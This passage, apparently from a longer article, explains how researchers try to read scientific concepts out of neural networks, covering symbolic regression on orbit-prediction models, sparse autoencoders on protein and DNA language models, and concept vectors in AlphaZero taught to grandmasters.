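The number of bottleneck units can be informative even when nobody understands what they store. SciNet also learned to predict measurements on qubits, the simplest quantum systems. Its error fell as the researchers widened the bottleneck to two units for one qubit and six for a pair. These numbers match quantum theory, in which a pure state of $n$ qubits has $2 \cdot 2^n - 2$ real parameters, so a physicist without the theory would have learned how many variables to look for.

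### Variables that nobody recognises

In each of these tests, the researchers could compare the bottleneck with textbook quantities. They warn that more complex systems may lead to entirely new representations, and that getting physical insight from these "remains challenging".

A network can store the right information in an awkward form. The planetary units show this, because any combination of the two angles also advances by a fixed amount each week. The sum advances by about 10.6 degrees, so the rule doesn't require the network to keep the angles separate. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a particle with mass $m$ and charge $q$. A network could store $m + q$ and $m - q$ without losing information, since half their sum is the mass and half their difference is the charge.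 But few experiments depend on $m + q$ alone, so physicists would not call it a meaningful quantity.

One way to keep the network from mixing physical quantities is to give it several decoders, each answering a different kind of question, and to penalise the amount of information passed to them. If the encoder stores mass and charge as $m + q$ and $m - q$, a decoder that needs only the mass must receive both numbers. If the encoder stores the mass separately, the decoder needs only one. The penalty therefore favours variables that match different experiments. For charged particles, this method separated the parameters that affect a single particle's motion from those that affect the interaction between particles. Physicists still have to choose the questions, and a poor choice could leave two quantities mixed.

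### Turning a unit into a formula

Symbolic regression can sometimes turn a variable into something that physicists can read. A program tries many formulas made from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and cosine. It looks for one that fits the numbers well, usually preferring short formulas. Suppose the energy unit gives these outputs:

| Angle $\theta$ | Speed $v$ | Output | $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + 1 - \cos\theta$ |
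|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\pi/2$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $\pi/3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first candidate is simple but wrong for two of the three states, and the second fits all three. A real search would need many more states, because plenty of formulas can fit just three.

If the unit computes a complicated function of the energy, the program may never find the formula. The analyst could instead fit the ratio of the sensitivities, which is $\sin\theta / v$ for any such function, and use calculus to recover the energy. Iten and colleagues suggest using symbolic regression on the encoder and decoder, or on the relation between a quantity physicists have proposed and the one the network stores.

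In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues searched for a formula to describe a network trained on orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravity. However, they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Such a search nearly always returns some formula, so a formula alone is not evidence that the network has learned a law.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The general-purpose network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whose force predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, had no physics built in. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. After the further training on forces, they applied symbolic regression to the strengths that it predicted. The correct formula is

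$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

Doing this for five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance. Another was $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. The network had apparently learned a collection of rules of thumb rather than one law.

The wrong formula is unlikely to be due to the symbolic regression or to a shortage of force examples. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law in every sample. They also trained a new network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

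A method can't extract a law that the model has not learned. Better sensitivity maps or a longer search for formulas would have described this network more accurately, but they would not have produced Newton's law. When an analysis finds no law, either the method has failed or the model has not learned one. Vafa and colleagues could tell which because they knew the law and could give the correct variables to a second model. Scientists looking for an unknown law can't make that comparison. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that their test requires someone to propose a law to test for.

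### Why the law was missing

Ziming Liu and colleagues examined the first network in *From Kepler to Newton*, published in February 2026, and found evidence that it had not learned the law, rather than having learned it and failed to show it after further training. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which were random at the start of training. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A linear formula for reading the coordinates back from these lists recovered 86% of the variance, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map of positions can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them, although it might have stored a better map in a nonlinear form that the formula would miss.

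They then trained new networks on simpler simulated orbits, using ordinary coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. The networks predicted the orbits well, but they still did not seem to use Newton's law. What they learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Variance of the force recovered | Variance of the ellipse's parameters recovered |
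|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue along it. With two, it has too little of the orbit to do that. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To predict how the path bends, the network needs the acceleration $a_t$, which comes from the gravitational force.

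Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose networks can learn Newtonian physics if their design favours simple local rules. Their results support the idea that a network's design decides which description it learns. But they measured what someone can read from the networks' internal numbers, which does not prove that the networks use it. Every simulated sun had the same gravitational strength, so the networks could not have learned how the force depends on mass. The researchers also knew in advance that Newton's equations need only two past positions and that force was the quantity to look for. They acknowledge that a program able to discover laws by itself would need another way to search a network's internal numbers for simple relationships.

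The networks with longer memories also predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. A physicist who chose to analyse the most accurate network would therefore have been studying one that had learned Kepler's ellipses, and might never have found the force.

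## Protein models and chess, where concepts are read from inside the network

In the pendulum example, one unit computed the total energy, so it was the obvious unit to analyse. Real networks rarely have a unit that matches a concept so neatly. One unit may respond to inputs that seem unrelated, such as the bees, car bodies and cats' heads in the first section, and one concept may be spread over many units. Sensitivity analysis and activation maximisation can still be applied to a single unit in such a network, but the result may not correspond to any concept a scientist would recognise. Researchers who study protein models and chess programs have therefore looked for concepts in combinations of units.

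### Three concepts in two units

Suppose two units must represent three concepts, and each input contains one of the concepts. The units take the values (1, 0) for concept A, (0, 1) for concept B and (0.6, 0.8) for concept C.

Activation maximisation on the first unit returns an input with A. The second unit responds to both B and C, but activation maximisation returns an input with B, because B produces a response of 1 and C only 0.8. No search on a single unit will return C, although the network represents C as clearly as A and B.

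The analyst can find C by maximising a combination of the units, $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$, which equals 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. In this picture, a concept is a direction in the space of the units' values, but nobody knows the directions in advance.

Researchers use the term superposition for this packing of many concepts into fewer units. It works only if few concepts occur at once. An input with A at strength 0.6 and B at strength 0.8 would produce the same two values as C alone, so if A and B often occurred together, the network would often confuse them with C.

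### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as many features, is a way of searching for these directions. Its encoder turns the internal numbers $x$ into a strength $f_i$ for each feature, which is zero or positive. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

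$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* uses this objective for a model of nanobodies, which are small antibodies.

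Suppose that the autoencoder has already found the directions of A, B and C, that $b$ is zero and that $\lambda = 0.1$. For an input with C, the units' values are (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder could describe them in several ways:

| Features used | Rebuilt values | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| A at 0.6 and B at 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
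| C at 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C at 0.95 | (0.57, 0.76) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

Two of the descriptions rebuild the values perfectly, and only the penalty favours C over the mixture of A and B. The last row has the lowest total, so the penalty has the side effect of making the autoencoder slightly understate how strongly a concept is present.

The objective rewards short descriptions and includes no measure of meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that shorten descriptions are also ones people can understand, but they have to check this separately for each kind of model.

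### Features in a protein language model

Proteins are chains of amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these chains, typically by predicting hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, with six layers of 320 units each. They trained sparse autoencoders on the numbers these layers produced for five million proteins, expanding each layer's 320 units into 10,240 features.

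They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records which parts of a protein bind other molecules, form particular structures and so on. They scored each match with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The precision $P$ is the share of the amino acids marked by a feature that belong to the concept. The recall $R$ is normally the share of the concept's amino acids that the feature marks, but this gives very specific features low scores. For example, one feature marks two positions in a type of domain (a distinct section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.011, so its $F_1$ would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raises this feature's recall and $F_1$ to 1. This rule is lenient, but they applied it to both units and features.

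A match needed a score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. These are the highest results for any layer:

| | Single units | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Number that matched a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The second row exaggerates the improvement, because there are 32 times as many features as units. As a share of the total, matches rose from about 14% to about 25%. The number of different concepts is more informative, though a larger set of features also has more chances to match something by luck. To test for this, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new features tracked single types of amino acid, but none matched the more complex biological concepts, so those matches depend on what ESM-2 had learned.

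They trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched the Swiss-Prot concepts. The second set of proteins guards against inflated scores, but this choice still favours autoencoders that reproduce known biology, which may not be the best ones for finding anything new.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing ESM-2's representations of whole proteins as well as of single amino acids. Many features were closely associated with terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, and others with particular protein families. In every autoencoder they trained, the features were more interpretable than single units. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives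 the example of expanding 480 units into 20,000 features.

Gujral and colleagues also trained transcoders, a variant that tracks how information changes from one layer to the next. In Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, the biophysicist James Fraser, who was not involved, describes their paper as one of several similar ones published at about the same time. For example, in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on protein models, hoping to learn about biology by studying the models. More than one team has therefore found readable features in these models.

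### Labels from the strongest examples

A new feature is only a number in a list, and somebody has to work out what it responds to. Researchers usually do this by looking for the inputs that activate it most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in D} f_i(x),$$

where $D$ is a collection of real proteins. This is activation maximisation again, applied to a feature instead of a unit and limited to inputs that exist. The limit prevents the unrealistic prototypes that a free search can produce. It doesn't remove the problem of correlated inputs, because related proteins share many properties, and any of these could be the one that activates the feature.

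Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the features across the layers. Simon and Zou asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to describe a sample of 1,200 features. They gave it about 40 proteins per feature, including some that activated the feature strongly, some weakly and some not at all. This is better than showing only the strongest examples, because those don't determine how the feature responds to other proteins.

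To test each description, Claude used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The test is useful, but Claude also received database information about the proteins, so a description that did little more than name a protein family could have scored well. The test also covered only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could pass without identifying which amino acids caused the response.

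Fraser has doubts about how far such labelling can go. He told Lius that when one AI system interprets another, researchers may need a third to interpret the result. He also said it is very hard to establish directly what the features reveal.

### Annotations missing from a database

Some feature activations that looked like mistakes turned out to reflect missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a single amino acid that binds a metal ion in a short motif called the Nudix box. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one. Simon and Zou found that InterPro, another database, did list a Nudix motif for that protein. A second feature revealed a missing label for a domain called peptidase S1, which other databases confirmed.

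Biologists already knew the information that Swiss-Prot was missing, so neither case is a discovery. InterPro confirms only that the protein contains the Nudix motif, not the motif's exact position.

A third feature comes closer to a new hypothesis. It marks amino acids around the binding sites of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activate it have no recorded binding sites. Simon and Zou used one protein with known sites to suggest where the others bind a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium. Biologists could test these suggestions by changing the suggested amino acids and measuring whether the protein still binds. Simon and Zou did not do this, and they say the suggestions need further validation.

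### From matching features to causal tests

A feature can match a concept without affecting the model's output. Simon and Zou therefore changed some features directly and checked how the predictions changed. They chose three features that respond to glycine, an amino acid, when it appears at every third position, as in collagen. They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places further on, and increased these features only at the glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. When they increased features that respond to glycine regardless of spacing, this affected only the position they had changed.

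By Hu and colleagues' standard, this shows that ESM-2 uses the features, at least in this simple case. Simon and Zou chose this case because the correct result was easy to recognise, and they expect more complex concepts to be harder to test.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* connects features with laboratory measurements. The researchers matched features to annotations such as binding sites. Then, for mutations that replace one amino acid with another, they counted the positions at which the mutation reduced a concept feature below its level in the normal protein. The more positions were affected, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory experiments, which the researchers had not used to find the features. ESM-2 was already good at predicting the effects of mutations, so the gain is mainly in explanation. A biologist can see that a mutation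 weakens a feature for, say, a binding site, and can check the binding, rather than learning only that the mutation is probably harmful.

### Genomes and a claimed Alzheimer's biomarker

Researchers have applied the same method to Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. Its developers reported a feature that responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. If the feature is reliable, biologists could use it to find prophages in unannotated genomes.

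*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this on other genomes. In some, the feature was active only in the prophages, but in others its signal was noisy or it responded to unrelated DNA. After some processing, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The feature therefore contains a good deal of information about prophages, but the label "prophage feature" oversimplifies what it responds to.

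The AI company Goodfire has also analysed Evo 2. In 2026, Goodfire and another company, Prima Mente, claimed to have found a biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) for Alzheimer's by interpreting a model. If the claim is correct, it is closer to a discovery than finding a missing database label. Doctors can check it without the model by measuring the biomarker in patients from other hospitals and seeing whether it separates those with Alzheimer's from those without. Because the claim comes from the companies that did the work, it is best treated as a hypothesis until an independent group has made such measurements.

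### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Much of the criticism comes from work on ordinary language models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* summarises the disappointments of 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features. Features that looked precise were often vague. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. When researchers used the features for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked just as well.

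Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *ProtSAE* that the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders on protein models often still mix several concepts, although these autoencoders were meant to separate them. They propose an autoencoder whose training is guided by biological meaning. If the guidance comes from existing annotations, it should help most with concepts that biologists already have.

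The features also depend on autoencoder settings that can't be determined from the data. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* tried 31 configurations on Evo 2, with 2,048 to 32,768 features, of which 4 to 128 could be active at once. A concept that forms one feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a large one, so an analyst who finds three features for one kind of binding site can't conclude that there are biologically three kinds. Checking whether the same feature appears in autoencoders of different sizes would help.

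The comparison with simpler methods seems less damaging for discovery than for practical use. The simplest alternative, a classifier trained on labelled examples, can only detect concepts that somebody has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it could in principle reveal a concept that nobody has thought of. The published successes don't yet show much of this advantage, because researchers recognised most of the features by comparing them with existing labels.

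Single units may also be more readable than researchers believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who re-examined an image unit that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He then studied GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 units. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of them. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

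If he is right, some units that seem to respond to unrelated things have a single meaning that people had overlooked. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that a partial account of a unit doesn't guarantee a complete one, and that a unit can play a different role in combination with others. In the example with two units, "responds to B" fairly describes the second unit's main meaning, but someone who had only that description wouldn't learn that the unit also helps to represent C.

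### Concept vectors in AlphaZero

Most of the protein work looked for concepts that biologists already had, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ones that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. One of the researchers, Been Kim, had also worked on the sanity checks for saliency maps and the impossibility theorems for attribution.

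AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because some concept is present in it, and that this concept is a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers. They looked for the direction with

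$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ contains those for a rejected line. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, so minimising it favours vectors that use few units. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

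Suppose a layer has two units. After one move, the preferred line gives (3, 4) and a rejected line gives (2, 2). After two moves, they give (2, 5) and (3, 3). The first unit is 1 higher in the preferred line after one move and 1 lower after two, while the second is 2 higher both times. Suppose the preferred line has to score at least 1 more than the rejected one each time, since without some minimum gap a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. The smallest solution is then $v = (0, 0.5)$, which ignores the first unit.

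They tested the method on concepts that chess players already know. For standard strategic themes, the vectors correctly ranked about 92% of new examples. Shifting AlphaZero's internal numbers along a theme's vector could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these vectors when it chooses moves.

### Filters for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors were useless or familiar. To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

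The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected chess positions that showed the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If a concept is useful, training on its positions should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

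The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between people, and computed the network's internal numbers for both. From each collection they extracted basic directions and measured how well a combination of them could rebuild the concept vector. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the human games provide only the direction (1, 0), the squared error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's games provide only (0, 1), the error is 0.36, and the novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed another 27.1%, so roughly 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both filters.

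The novelty test only compares how AlphaZero represents two sets of games, so a concept could pass even if some players have known it for years. The researchers note that one idea, provoking a pawn move with a bishop and then retreating, is familiar from human play. Its place in a plan that later involved giving up the queen seemed new.

### Four grandmasters

The last test was on people. Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

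| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Their comments also suggest some understanding. One player had missed AlphaZero's idea of provoking the pawn move and, after seeing the solution, explained why the weakness mattered. This player then found two of AlphaZero's four moves on new puzzles for the same concept, having found none before. With another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a player chose the right move on a puzzle in the first phase but the wrong move on a puzzle in the last.

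The numbers are small, and the fourth player's improvement amounts to one puzzle. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier. More seriously, the study had no comparison group of players. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might learn that it gives less weight to material than people do and often switches between the two sides of the board. That would help with any AlphaZero puzzle, whether or not the player had grasped the concept being taught. The researchers had ruled out this kind of general improvement for the student network by training it on random positions. They could do the same for people by giving some players solutions from unrelated concepts before the final test.

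### From chess puzzles to science

Schut and colleagues used puzzles so that nobody had to put the concepts into words, and relied on the grandmasters' skill at seeing what different positions have in common. They also linked each new concept to known ones, such as space or king safety, but these links show which known concepts tend to accompany it and don't define it. A grandmaster can use an idea at the board without naming it, whereas in the study of judges, people had to name a feature before anyone could test it on real photographs.

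This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method in science. In late 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. According to a Russian summary of it, 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), Kim acknowledges that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also thinks scientists would hardly be satisfied with solving problems if they couldn't explain the method to their colleagues. She still considers the work urgent, though she sees no guarantee that researchers can learn from complex scientific networks.

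Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes what could happen if they can't. Scientists might come to trust AI-generated results without fully understanding them, as chess players already trust the moves of chess programs. Medicine offers a partial precedent, since doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works. But people found metformin through a long series of their own experiments, and clinical trials could show that it helped patients.

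Answers are also unusually easy to mark in chess, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is a reasonable standard. When a grandmaster disagrees with it, the grandmaster has usually missed something. The answers of a network trained on proteins or planetary orbits can't be used as a standard in the same way, because a biologist who learned to predict them perfectly would also learn the network's mistakes.
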